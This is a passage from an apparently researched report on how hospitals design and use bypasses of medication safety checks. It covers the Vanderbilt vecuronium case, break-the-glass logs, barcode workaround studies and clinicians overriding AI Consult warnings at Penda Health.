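Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its override list in March 2018. It kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because its working group judged that not having it in an emergency was the greater danger. After the inspectors' visit that November, the hospital renamed these drugs in its software so that each name began with "PARALYZING AGENT", and staff had to type "PARA" to find them by override. It also added an on-screen warning that the patient must be on a ventilator, and required two nurses to check the drug before giving it.

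After the renaming, a nurse who types "VE" no longer sees vecuronium, and a nurse who knows the rule finds the drug as fast as before. But someone who types the first letters of rocuronium in an emergency gets no result, so the hospital had to put signs on the cabinets.

### The prosecution

Vaught told the patient's doctors what she had done as soon as a colleague spotted the error. Prosecutors later charged her with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. According to ISMP, the District Attorney's office said her decision to use the override was central to the indictment. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The Tennessee nursing board had already revoked her licence. WHYY's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to 3 years probation* reports that the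 judge granted her judicial diversion, so the court would expunge the conviction if she completed her probation.

ISMP opposed the charges. It pointed out that nurses use overrides every day, for good reason, and argued that prosecution would make staff less willing to report errors. The American Nurses Association said much the same after the verdict.

The case matters for design because a nurse who believes that prosecutors will treat using the bypass as evidence of recklessness has a reason to use a workaround instead. A hospital can promise not to discipline staff for honest use of the bypass, though it can't promise that prosecutors won't charge them. But it can keep a clear written list of when staff may use the bypass, so that a nurse who followed it can show that she did.

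### Who can use the bypass, and what it covers

The simplest rule is to let anyone who is allowed to carry out an action use the bypass for it. This takes no extra time, because staff have already logged in. Limiting the override to qualified staff would not have stopped Vaught, who was a registered nurse from intensive care. Reserving the bypass for senior staff might reduce casual use, but a junior nurse could then spend minutes at night looking for a senior colleague.

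The patient's condition could also trigger the bypass. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose this for restricted records. A clinician sends readings such as heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure, and the software opens only the parts of the record relevant to the emergency. They tested the system in simulation, with synthetic data. At an AI gate, a falling oxygen level could open the drawer without anyone pressing a button. But many patients have no monitor attached, and a patient in severe pain may have normal readings, so staff would still need a manual bypass.

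Hospitals must also decide which drugs or actions are eligible for bypass. ISMP advises them to keep the override list to a handful of drugs, and says they can set it by drug, user and cabinet. A list that short wouldn't suit an AI gate, because the AI can stall on any order. It makes more sense to allow bypass by default and exclude a few treatments that are dangerous and seldom urgent, such as most chemotherapy. Those orders would go to a pharmacist.

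A bypass can cover one action, one patient, one login session or a whole ward. Suppose the AI is down when a nurse starts a round of three drugs for each of four patients, and each bypass takes 15 seconds. In the middle column, the AI stays down for the whole round, while in the last column it recovers after the second drug.

| The bypass covers | Time the nurse spends on bypasses | Drugs that skip the check needlessly |
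|---|---|---|
| One action | 3 minutes | 0 |
| One patient | 1 minute | 1 |
| One session | 15 seconds | 10 |
| The whole ward | None | 10, plus those of every other nurse |

A bypass that covers one action is a good default, because keeping the check on the other orders is worth an extra three minutes over a whole drug round. A bypass that covers one patient is suitable for a resuscitation, when a team gives several drugs within minutes. A ward-wide bypass is effectively downtime, which a pharmacist or manager should declare.

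### The reason, the fallback check and the second person

The user then gives a reason for the bypass. Skipping this step saves a few seconds but makes later review much harder. Picking a reason code from a list of about five might take three seconds, and typing a reason might take 20.

ISMP recommends that a cabinet interrupt every attempt to remove a paralysing drug and require the user to choose its purpose from a list with no "other" option. It also recommends that the user confirm the patient is or will be on a ventilator. This makes the reason a safety check as well as a record. If Vaught's only choices had been "inserting a breathing tube" and "patient already on a ventilator", neither would have fitted a claustrophobic patient waiting for a scan, and she might have looked at the drug's name again. ISMP concedes that the cabinet may not be able to block the drawer based on the answer,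 in which case the question works only if the nurse stops to think about it.

The argument against offering "other" as a bypass reason is that it becomes the quickest answer for everyone, and reviewers learn nothing from it. But if the list leaves out a real need, staff have to choose a false reason or give up. The warfarin alert in Philadelphia had such a gap. A hospital that removes "other" should first test its list on a few months of past cases, and let staff ring a pharmacist when nothing fits.

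Giving a reason for skipping the AI doesn't make the order safer, so the control also needs a fallback check. Fixed rules for allergies, duplicate drugs and maximum doses can run inside the cabinet or record system in under a second, even if the AI's server is down. A nurse can read the patient's drug list in perhaps 15 seconds. Calling a pharmacist may take several minutes but will probably catch more.

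The fallback should check for the same errors the AI checks for. ISMP recommends barcode scanning wherever staff give drugs, and in Vaught's case a scan would probably have shown that the vial didn't match the order. A scan wouldn't help the patient on olanzapine, because the doctor did order metoclopramide. Someone has to compare the new drug with the ones the patient already takes.

For high-risk drugs, ISMP also wants a witness. The cabinet would prompt for a second practitioner, who would check the patient, drug, strength, route and purpose, using the electronic order if there is one. Some cabinets already have this prompt, and hospitals can switch it on for particular drugs. The check might add 20 seconds if a colleague is nearby, but it could add minutes on a night shift with two nurses at opposite ends of a ward.

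A witness helps only if they check independently. Vaught had a second nurse with her, a new colleague she was training, and remembered talking to that nurse about the next job while she typed. A trainee may not feel able to question the choice. Patient Safety Solutions acknowledges that double checks have problems and wouldn't require one for every drug, but it would require one for removing a paralysing drug. When a paralysing drug is needed quickly, it is usually for an emergency intubation, and a team is normally already at the bedside.

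### Expiry and notice

Patients Know Best, which runs an online record that patients can see, has a working break-the-glass flow that covers most of what remains. Its *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes the steps. A professional finds the patient in the organisation's list, clicks the name, clicks "Ask for access" and chooses the option for emergency access for the patient's safety. The professional then sees a message that this route is only for emergencies and that the audit trail will log the event, and opens the record with one more click.

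That takes five clicks after finding the patient, or perhaps ten seconds. Access lasts until the professional logs out, and the software does not add the patient to their team. Registered patients get an email about the access and can see in their own log who used the route. The organisation's privacy officer gets a report of every case.

An AI bypass could copy several parts of this directly. Users see the message about the audit before they get access, so it can deter someone who is merely curious, and nobody has to grant permission. But a single reason is too crude, because "Patient's safety" would be true of almost every AI bypass and a reviewer would learn nothing from it.

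An AI bypass also should not last until log-out. A professional who has opened a record may need to go back to it several times, but a nurse who stays logged in for six hours would skip the AI check for six hours, long after the AI had recovered. The bypass should end when the drawer closes or the order goes through. For a resuscitation, a timer of perhaps 30 minutes would work, with a single tap to extend it.

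The notice should go to a pharmacist, who can act on it. A patient can recognise an unfamiliar name in an access log, but can't easily judge whether a nurse should have waited for a drug check. Notices take none of the nurse's time, but the pharmacist has to review them. At NUHS's volume of 6,600 orders a day, a bypass rate of 2% would produce 132 notices, which at three minutes each would take more than six and a half hours. The software should interrupt the pharmacist only for high-risk drugs and for late AI warnings, and put the rest on a list.

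### How much should the control slow people down?

Extra steps, which designers call friction, can stop a mistake or discourage casual use, but they also slow the response in real emergencies and give staff a reason to find a workaround. The best evidence on this trade-off concerns how many letters of a drug's name a nurse must type.

Since 2019, ISMP has recommended requiring at least five letters of a drug's name to search a cabinet. Since Vaught's arrest that year, Kaiser Health News has found at least seven other incidents in which hospital staff searched a cabinet with three letters or fewer and then gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. Hospitals don't have to report most mix-ups, so the real number is probably much higher. At Asante, a US health system, a nurse typed one or two letters and gave epinephrine instead of ephedrine. Asante then decided to require five letters.

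Requiring five letters would probably have stopped Vaught too, because "VERSE" matches no generic name and the override search would have returned no results. Requiring three would have been less safe than it looks. "VER" rules out vecuronium, but it could have brought up verapamil, a heart drug.

A children's hospital system in Dallas tested the change with nurses on shift before it began requiring five letters of a drug's name, instead of one, for an override. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* describes the practice overrides, which nurses did on real cabinets with no patient waiting. An override took 11 seconds on average, and 65% of the nurses needed no help with spelling. The others mostly asked a colleague, although they had a list of drug names from the team. This worried the team because the colleague might not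 know the spelling either.

The test has limits. The article doesn't include a time for the old one-letter search, so the added delay is unknown, though it must be less than 11 seconds. Nurses are also calmer in a practice run than in a real emergency. The team exempted anaesthesia carts, which hold few drugs and open only to anaesthesia staff. It also added common synonyms to the search and posted on each cabinet a code linking to the spelling list.

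Complaints since then have been mostly about spelling. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that hospitals have told ISMP that the longer search makes typos and misspellings, such as "morfine", worse. ISMP's *Call to Action* (2024) adds that some staff forget the rule in an emergency and fail to find drugs such as reversal agents. It suggests pinning these drugs to the top of the screen so that nobody has to search for them.

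ISMP also now wants cabinets to go beyond five letters, narrowing the results with each letter typed until one name remains. Michael Cohen, its president emeritus, told AORN (2022), the association of operating-room nurses, that very few pairs of drug names share their first five letters. But *Call to Action* cites a 2024 study that looked for the longest overlap in each hospital's list of drug names. The most common result was 14 letters, and for high-alert drugs it was six. Both can be true, because a single pair of names can determine the longest overlap in a list. Hydroxychloroquine and hydroxyzine, for example, share seven letters.

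The harm from an 11-second delay depends on the patient. In the earlier invented example, delay did 0.5 units of harm a minute to a patient having a seizure, so 11 seconds would do about 0.09 units. That is more than half of the 0.16 units that the whole AI check was worth. For a stable patient on a routine tablet, the same delay would do about 0.0002 units of harm. A hospital that gives every bypass the same number of steps will therefore have too many for the patient having a seizure or too few for the stable patient.

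The AMA similarly objects to break-the-glass screens on all employee records and would put the extra step where the risk is. It would keep the screen only on the records of employees who request it. It also thinks the screen can work well for outside users, such as another hospital's emergency department, who must give a clinical reason before opening a restricted record.

Steps also differ in which errors they can catch. Typing more letters removes wrong drugs from the screen, and choosing a purpose may reveal that the drug is wrong. A box that asks "Are you sure?" takes a second or two and catches almost nothing, because a nurse who has picked the wrong drug by mistake believes it is the right one. The red STAT box at Vanderbilt was similar. Hospitals should cut confirmation boxes like these first.

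Staff will also use the bypass more if the AI gate is slow or the approved order is hard to find, however many steps the bypass has. Vaught went to the override because the ordinary search had failed. Making the bypass harder to use would leave such problems in place and make workarounds more attractive.

### When the AI does not answer in time

An AI gate can also fail in a way that the Vanderbilt cabinet did not, by returning no result. The software can then keep the order blocked, which makes the patient wait for the server, or let it through without a message, which is fast but makes the order look like one the AI has cleared. The safest behaviour is to show that the order is unchecked and offer a bypass. The software should display "No warnings" only after the model has returned a result.

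The software needs a cut-off after which it treats the AI's answer as late. Suppose the AI answers 95% of orders within three seconds and 99% within eight, and the rest take many minutes. At 6,600 orders a day, a three-second cut-off would warn staff of a late answer 330 times, and in 264 of those cases the answer would arrive within the next five seconds. Staff would soon learn to ignore the warning. An eight-second cut-off would produce 66 warnings a day, all for answers that would take many minutes.

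The hospital then has to decide how long to hold the order, and the waiting rule gives a sensible limit. If the nurse would catch half of the errors by reading the drug list, the AI adds 0.08 units of protection. The vomiting patient loses 0.01 units a minute, so in that case the limit is 8 minutes.

Nobody knows when a stalled AI will answer, but the 8-minute limit on waiting caps the harm to the patient. If the answer arrives within 8 minutes, waiting was the right choice. If it doesn't, the patient loses 0.16 units, 0.08 from the wait and 0.08 from the missing check. Bypassing immediately would have limited the loss to 0.08. With the limit, the patient therefore never loses more than twice as much as under the best choice in hindsight. A hospital whose records show that stalls usually last half an hour can do better by offering the bypass at once.

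The AI should keep checking the order after the bypass. If it then finds a problem, the software should send a warning straight to the nurse and the pharmacist and hold the next dose until one of them has dealt with it. An all-clear can go into the record.

Software should also count late answers across the hospital. If ten checks stall within five minutes, ten nurses should not each have to wait eight minutes. The software should alert whoever can declare downtime and, in the meantime, offer the bypass immediately on every order. It should return to normal only after several test orders have come back on time, or the gate may switch on and off repeatedly.

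### A complete example, screen by screen

Here is how the control could work for the patient who needs metoclopramide and is taking olanzapine. The hospital, wording and times are invented.

| Time (min:sec) | What the screen shows | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | "AI check running", and a button marked "Patient can't wait" | The nurse logs in to the cabinet and selects the order, which appears under both its brand and generic names. |
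| 0:08 | "NOT CHECKED. The AI is late. You can go ahead without it after 8 minutes." Buttons: "Patient can't wait", "Ring the pharmacist", "Message me" | She taps "Message me" and goes back to the patient. |
| 8:00 | On her phone: "Still not checked. You can now go ahead without the AI." | She returns to the cabinet. |
| 8:30 | "Reason: AI did not answer", already filled in, and a note that the hospital logs every bypass | She confirms with one tap. |
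| 8:32 | The patient's eight current drugs and what each is for. Fixed rules have already found no allergy, duplicate or excessive dose. | She reads the list for 15 seconds, doesn't see the problem with olanzapine, and taps "Nothing found". |
| 8:47 | "This dose only. The next dose needs an AI check." | The drawer opens, and the bypass goes on the pharmacist's list. |
| 20:00 | On the nurse's and the pharmacist's phones: "Late AI warning: metoclopramide with olanzapine. Next dose on hold." | The nurse watches the patient for restlessness and muscle spasms. The pharmacist rings the doctor, who chooses another drug. |

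The nurse spends about 27 seconds on the control, including the first eight. The fallback check fails in this example, but the late warning still protects the patient from a second dose.

If the patient were having a seizure and needed lorazepam, the nurse would immediately tap "Patient can't wait" and choose "seizure" from a short list. The drawer would open after about four seconds. The screen would show any allergies while the drawer opened, without another tap. On most days the AI would have answered by then.

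A paralysing drug would need two more steps. The screen would offer two purposes, "inserting a breathing tube now" and "patient already on a ventilator", and a second member of staff would have to read the drug's name and tap their badge. With a team at the bedside, this might add 20 seconds. A nurse who had come to the cabinet for a sedative would find that neither purpose applied.

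## Do bypasses become routine?

Hospitals build bypass controls for rare cases, but where researchers have counted, staff have often used them every day, mostly when there was no emergency. Few researchers have followed a control long enough to see whether its use grows, so the evidence that bypassing is common is much better than the evidence that it slowly becomes a habit.

### Counts from four older controls

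*Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (Paterson, Manning and Schmidt, 2022) found frequent, avoidable overrides of drug cabinets when nobody needed the drug immediately, even in a paediatric emergency department, where overrides should be easiest to justify. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025), a review of 54 studies of cabinets, also lists frequent overrides outside emergencies as a safety problem.

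Ordinary wards have the same problem. In 2013 and 2014, Pennsylvania hospitals reported 583 safety events that involved an override, most of them at drug cabinets. Medical and surgical wards reported the most events, while intensive care units and emergency departments together reported fewer than a quarter. Ordinary wards have many more patients, so these reports can't be turned into an override rate.

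A surgical intensive care unit at a US Veterans Affairs hospital measured how often staff overrode its drug cabinet. *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* covers January 2019 to February 2020, when staff made 1,783 overrides for 616 patients, mainly to get controlled drugs and antibiotics. The monthly override rate for all drugs in the cabinet fell from 7.63% to 2.90%.

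There are larger counts for barcode scanning. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, analysed logs from four hospitals on the US East Coast for December 2005. Nurses gave 307,698 doses that month, 31,772 of them (10.3%) without a scan that confirmed the drug. The software allowed this if they entered a reason. Koppel and colleagues call these overrides, but most were closer to bypasses, because the scan had failed and the nurse had no result to disagree with.

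The logs left out anything nurses did without recording it in the software. Koppel and colleagues found 15 kinds of workaround by watching and interviewing nurses. Some nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes and carts, or wore them on their belts, and scanned those instead of the patients' wristbands.

Direct observation in four Dutch hospitals produced a much higher figure. Between 2014 and 2016, trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses on their drug rounds and saw them give 5,793 doses. The nurses used at least one workaround for 3,633 doses, or 62.7%, and scanned no barcodes at all for 1,307. They knew they were being watched, but not exactly what the students were recording. These counts come from *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020). An earlier paper on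 the same data, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), gives 66% in its conclusion.

The Dutch figure is higher than Koppel's partly because the hospitals differed and the Dutch definition was broader, including scanning a drug too early and treating a patient who had no wristband. But a log also counts only the nurses who use the approved route, so a hospital that relies on its log could greatly underestimate how many problems it has.

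In the Dutch study, the odds of a medication error were 3.06 times as high when the nurse used a workaround (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The error rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 10% of properly scanned doses involved an error, an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply errors in about 25% of doses given with a workaround, or 2.5 times the rate.

The workarounds may not have caused all of the extra errors. Omitted drugs made up 78% of the errors, and skipping a scan isn't an obvious reason to forget a drug, although a nurse who scans a drug early and is then called away might forget to give it. A busy round could cause both the workaround and the omission.

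A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts on electronic orders, the range people usually quote. These were overrides or dismissed warnings rather than bypasses, because the clinicians had received the output.

Alerts can be useful even at the top of that range. If an alert fires on 100 orders and changes four of them, it has a 96% override rate, but those four changes might matter a great deal. However, the evidence of benefit is weaker in better studies. Bell and colleagues found that 8 of 13 randomised trials reported better prescribing, compared with 50 of 56 studies with other designs.

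The most extreme count of bypasses is for emergency access to records. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined logs from a Norwegian hospital record system that let staff open records outside their normal permissions if they gave a reason. In one month, staff opened about 54% of 99,352 patients' records this way. Of the system's 12,258 users, 43% used the exception, more than 295,000 times in total. Those users averaged about 56 uses each, or two to three per working day.

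Rostad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the exception too often and too widely for it to be a real exception. The log was also too long to review properly. At one minute per use, reviewing a month's entries would have kept about 30 people busy full time.

The Porto hospital that had developed an early break-the-glass design later used it to protect genetic test reports, which Portuguese law restricts to a defined group of professionals. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, counted 5,608 attempts by people outside that group between May 2009 and December 2012. In 3,071 of these attempts (55%) the person went ahead, and in the other 2,537 the person backed out after the warning appeared. Breaking the glass was the usual way to open these reports, since people outside the group made 91% of all attempts.

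### Does use grow over time?

Most of these counts were taken at a single point in time, so they can't show whether staff gradually stopped respecting a control or whether it never suited their work. The Porto logs cover more than five years, including 18 months before the hospital introduced the warning, and they fit the second explanation better.

Before the warning, people outside the authorised group opened about 47 genetic reports a month. Afterwards, they made about 127 attempts a month to open them. Ferreira and colleagues ask why attempts increased so much. A likely reason is that the number of reports also rose, from 2,875 to 7,774. The rate was about 16 attempts a month per 1,000 reports in both periods.

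Ferreira and colleagues also followed the three people who broke the glass most often.

| User | Went ahead, 2009–2010 | Went ahead, 2011–2012 | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 of 81 attempts (58%) | 90 of 155 (58%) | Urgency, 134 times out of 137 |
| B | 67 of 134 (50%) | 64 of 125 (51%) | "I belong or should belong to the authorised group", every time |
| C | 73 of 95 (77%) | 53 of 72 (74%) | Had ordered the test, 124 times out of 126 |

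These users went ahead at nearly the same rate in the later period, which suggests they had not learned to click through the warning. The reasons they gave look more automatic. User C's reason may well have been true each time, but it is harder to believe that user A had an urgent need on almost every occasion.

Three people are a small sample, and some attempts that look abandoned may not have been. When users backed out, they closed the window instead of pressing the button provided 93% of the time. Some may have thought the warning was a fault and tried again.

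The effect of the warfarin alert in Philadelphia was largest in the first three months and then weakened, which is consistent with clinicians getting used to it.

Staff can also start working around a control on its first day. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes the first nurse its writers watched when they introduced barcode scanning. The drug's label was smudged, so the nurse copied the label from the ordering system and pasted it in, which defeated the purpose of the scan. The article also cites a 2021 observational study by Mulac and colleagues, which found that problems with barcode scanning were still widespread.

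### How an exception becomes normal

When use does grow, the usual explanation is normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation get so used to departing from a standard that they no longer see it as a departure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier shuttle flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they and their managers became more willing to treat the damage as acceptable.

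At a drug cabinet that requires an AI check, bypasses might start to become routine when a patient is vomiting and the AI's result is late. The nurse bypasses the check, the patient gets the drug sooner, and nothing goes wrong. Next time, she waits less before pressing the button. A new colleague sees her do it and assumes this is normal on the ward. After a year, it seems odd for a nurse to wait for the check.

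Bypasses can become routine even among careful people because the harm is too rare for any one of them to see. In the earlier invented example, about one in 625 bypasses lets through a dangerous order that the AI would have caught. A nurse who bypasses the check once a week would let one through about every 12 years on average, even without a fallback check.

If her hospital had the 132 bypasses a day worked out earlier, however, such an order would get through about every five days. The nurse could reasonably conclude from her own experience that bypassing is safe, and only someone who looked at the whole hospital would find out that it isn't.

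None of the counts above follows a ward through this whole process. Koppel and colleagues come closest, noting that hospitals may have adopted some former workarounds as "best practices", which their list would then have missed. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 review, includes a study of nurses who got around the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. Both are examples of a standard shifting to fit what people already do, but neither paper measures how often that happens or how long it takes.

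### Causes in the person and in the system

Many bypasses happen simply because the required step didn't work. Koppel and colleagues list 31 causes of barcode workarounds. They class 12 as organisational, 11 as technological and three as task-related, and the rest concern the patient or the surroundings. The reasons nurses entered in the December 2005 logs show which causes were common.

| Reason logged | Doses | Share of the 31,772 |
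|---|---|---|
| Barcode would not scan, cause not specified | 24,620 | 77% |
| Barcode missing, torn or otherwise unreadable | 5,062 | 16% |
| Unusual case, such as a drug the patient brought from home | 1,385 | 4% |
| Supplied dose or form did not match the order | 1,098 | 3% |
| Equipment failure, such as a flat battery | 575 | 2% |
| Scanning was slower or harder than another method, including in emergencies | 35 | 0.1% |

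Some doses are listed under more than one reason, but emergencies can still account for almost none of the total. Nurses mostly reported faults they couldn't fix themselves. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode.

These figures probably overstate system faults and understate nurses' own choices, because they rely on the reasons nurses entered, and few would record that they skipped a scan to save effort. The largest category combines bad barcodes with bad scanners, and a nurse who had barely tried to scan the drug could also have picked it.

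The Dutch study avoids this problem because observers recorded the workarounds. Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. The odds of one were 5.61 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer. The odds were 3.60 times as high on the evening round, between 6 pm and 10 pm, as on the early morning round. Workarounds were also more likely on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays, which workload alone may not explain.

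Nurses with more than two years' experience were not significantly more or less likely to use workarounds than newer ones. This counts against the idea that nurses develop the habit individually over the years, but newcomers could still pick up a ward's habit in their first few weeks, as in the cabinet example. The four hospitals had all used barcodes for at least two years, so such a habit may have formed before the students arrived.

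The share of drugs with a barcode made no significant difference either, which seems to contradict the American logs. But the Dutch study compared hospitals just above and below 99%, so it couldn't show what happens when many barcodes are missing. Missing wristbands and similar problems with scanning the patient accounted for 28% of the workarounds.

*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, also points to barriers in the system, including missing or unusable barcodes, inflexible software, poor maintenance and distractions at work.

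In the barcode logs, nurses gave a late order as the reason for only eight doses. Late orders probably matter much more at a drug cabinet, where the nurse has to wait for someone else to act before the drawer will open. In the Pennsylvania reports, the most common problem with a cabinet override was a drug that nobody was authorised to give, for example because the patient had no order for it. These reports can't show whether a doctor was slow to enter an order or a nurse chose the wrong patient.

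In Porto, the main fault seems to have been the list of authorised people. When users typed their own reason for opening a genetic report, 52% wrote that they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. These doctors needed to read the results, but the hospital had given them no ordinary way to do so, and training would not have changed that.

### Measures that lowered the rate

The Veterans Affairs hospital tried three of ISMP's recommended measures: one-to-one teaching for nurses, an override list, and tighter limits on which drugs nurses could override. The researchers used an interrupted time series to check whether the level or trend of the override rate changed after each measure.

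Only the teaching had a clear overall effect, with overrides falling significantly afterward and staying lower. Neither the override list nor the limits on nurses' privileges made a significant difference overall, but the limits did reduce overrides for the item staff overrode most, infusions of the strong opioid painkiller fentanyl.

The study had no comparison unit, so other changes in the same months could explain part of the fall. If the list and the limits came after the teaching, there were also fewer overrides left for them to prevent. The fall from 7.63% to 2.90% covers all drugs, but only from November 2019 onwards, so it can't be attributed to the teaching alone.

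The teaching may have worked, despite evidence that most causes lie in the system, because nurses in this unit could usually have waited for the pharmacist. People can be persuaded to use a workable alternative, but a nurse holding a drug with a torn barcode has none. Koppel and colleagues warn that repeating or adding rules may not reduce workarounds, and report that changes to software and hospital policies did reduce several of them. One group of hospitals replaced the batteries in all its machines after finding that constant charging was wearing them out.

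A hospital can use its log to decide what to fix first. If Koppel's four hospitals had made every barcode readable, the 5,062 doses in that category would have scanned normally and the bypass rate would have fallen from 10.3% to 8.7%. Unexplained scanning failures accounted for up to 8 of the 10.3 percentage points, so finding their causes would have been a better first step than reprinting labels.

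Hospitals can reduce the use of emergency access by changing who needs it. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis that drew on audit logs, workshops and observation, concludes that permissions should follow the process of care. In Porto, for example, the software could have given access to anyone who had ordered the test. Following the AMA's advice to keep break-the-glass screens off most employees' charts, where they rarely protect anyone, would also reduce the number of bypasses.

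Removing a gate is a poor solution if it still catches errors. In one year at Koppel's four hospitals, barcode alerts apparently led nurses to change the drug or the patient instead of overriding the alert 23,828 times, or nearly four times per 1,000 scans of a drug or patient. The hospitals would have lost these apparent corrections if they had given up scanning because of the 10.3% override rate.

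### Would staff do the same with an AI check?

Experience with older controls suggests that staff will frequently bypass an AI gate if its answers are often late, if it lacks the data it needs, or if some staff on the ward are not authorised to use it. As with the older controls, harm from any one bypass would be rare, so few nurses would ever see a bypass go wrong.

Bypasses should be less likely to become routine if the AI answers within seconds and raises few false alarms, because nurses then have little reason to bypass it. But if the AI is slow for ten days, staff will bypass it many times with good reason, and some may keep doing so out of habit once it is fast again.

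An AI check, such as the polyp detector described earlier, can fail without any visible sign like a torn barcode. Nurses and doctors will form their own ideas, some of them correct, about which patients it gets wrong, and will bypass it for those patients.

A new version of the model can make clinicians' beliefs about its errors outdated. Suppose the first version gives false warnings on 40% of orders for dialysis patients, and nurses on a kidney ward learn to press the bypass button for these orders. The developer then releases a second version that gives false warnings on only 5%. The nurses have no way of noticing, because they get the drug before the model answers. Clinicians who override warnings after reading them would be more likely to notice the improvement.

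An update to the model can also raise the bypass rate. If it doubles the response time, for example, the rate may rise on every ward in the same week, even though nobody's attitude has changed. A gradual rise on one ward over several months is more likely to come from a local problem, such as a habit or a shortage of staff. To distinguish these causes, a hospital needs to calculate the bypass rate for each version of the model and tell staff what each update changed.

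If the AI keeps checking orders after each bypass, the hospital can also count the problems that staff missed. With 132 bypasses a day, the invented hospital would find about six dangerous orders a month. Telling the wards about them would correct the impression that nothing goes wrong. But if the model flagged 5% of safe orders, it would also produce nearly 200 false warnings a month. A pharmacist would have to remove those before the wards were told, or the nurses would conclude that they had been right to skip the check.

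## How often do clinicians proceed against a live AI warning?

In live care, clinicians have gone against roughly a quarter to a half of the AI warnings that researchers have tracked. The range is wide partly because each study counted something different. Nearly all of these cases are overridden or dismissed warnings, so they are weaker evidence of how often staff would bypass an AI check that hadn't finished.

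The fullest record comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The two groups it describes add up to 39,579, so one of the figures may be a mistake. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each clinic an AI tool called AI Consult. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who treat patients on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship.

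### How AI Consult works

AI Consult runs in the background and uses GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. Each time a clinician fills in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves on, the software automatically sends the record so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

A green tick means the model detected no problems. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. They can then leave everything as it is or change the decision, which the model checks again.

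The red pop-up is therefore a soft stop, an AI warning that clinicians can bypass. The final record does not show whether the clinician read the warning before bypassing it.

Yellow warnings can matter too. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow box prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Penda's main measure counts only red warnings, so it would not have counted this one if she had ignored it.

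### The left-in-red rate

Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of all visits in which the last AI check in at least one category was red. The categories include history, tests, diagnosis and treatment.

Suppose the model gives red warnings for an antibiotic and for a missing temperature reading. The clinician drops the antibiotic, and the new check of the treatment comes back green, but nobody takes the temperature. The visit counts as "left in red" because one category ended red. If the clinician had also taken the temperature, the visit would not count, despite its two red warnings.

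The rate's denominator is all visits, including those with no red warning, so it is not the share of warnings that clinicians overrode. It also needs a comparison group, because a red result can clear without anyone seeing it, for example when a clinician fills in a missing detail later. Penda made this comparison by running the tool in shadow mode for clinicians who didn't have access to it. The model checked their records in the same way, and the software stored the results without showing them.

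| Share of visits | Clinicians who saw the warnings | Clinicians in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, start of the study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, after software fixes and coaching | 20% | 40% |
| Started red, start of the study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Started red, end of the study | 35% | 45–50% |

"Started red" means that the first check in at least one category was red.

At first, showing clinicians the warnings made almost no difference. They had been trained, but nobody followed up on what they did with the tool. From March, Penda appointed peer champions at each clinic, coached clinicians individually, and sent them their own left-in-red rates, showing which tenth of their colleagues they fell into. The rate then fell to half that of the shadow group. Penda had made the software faster and more reliable in the meantime, so the drop can't be attributed to coaching alone.

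Many warnings were still active when the visit ended. Of all visits, 35% started red and 20% ended red, so at most 57% of those that started red also ended red. The same calculation gives 80% to 89% for the shadow group.

The improvement also varied between clinicians. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, while the one at the 90th percentile got worse towards the end.

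### Unseen, unread or rejected

A high left-in-red rate can mean that clinicians never saw the warnings, didn't read them, or read them and disagreed. Penda found examples of each.

**Unseen or late warnings**

During the first month, Penda staff sat in on consultations and found that the tool was often too slow to be useful. Response times had risen sharply as more clinicians used it at once. After engineers rewrote the code, answers took under three seconds on average.

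Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the drugs, so the advice came too late however fast the model was. Penda had already dropped an early design that ran the check only when the patient went to the pharmacy or laboratory, because by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

In the most serious case, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The model had raised several red warnings that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the visit took place early in the first month, when red warnings were not yet reliably visible and the software didn't record acknowledgements.

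A patient in the shadow group also died, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model had raised several red warnings in that case too, but they were not shown because the model was running in shadow mode.

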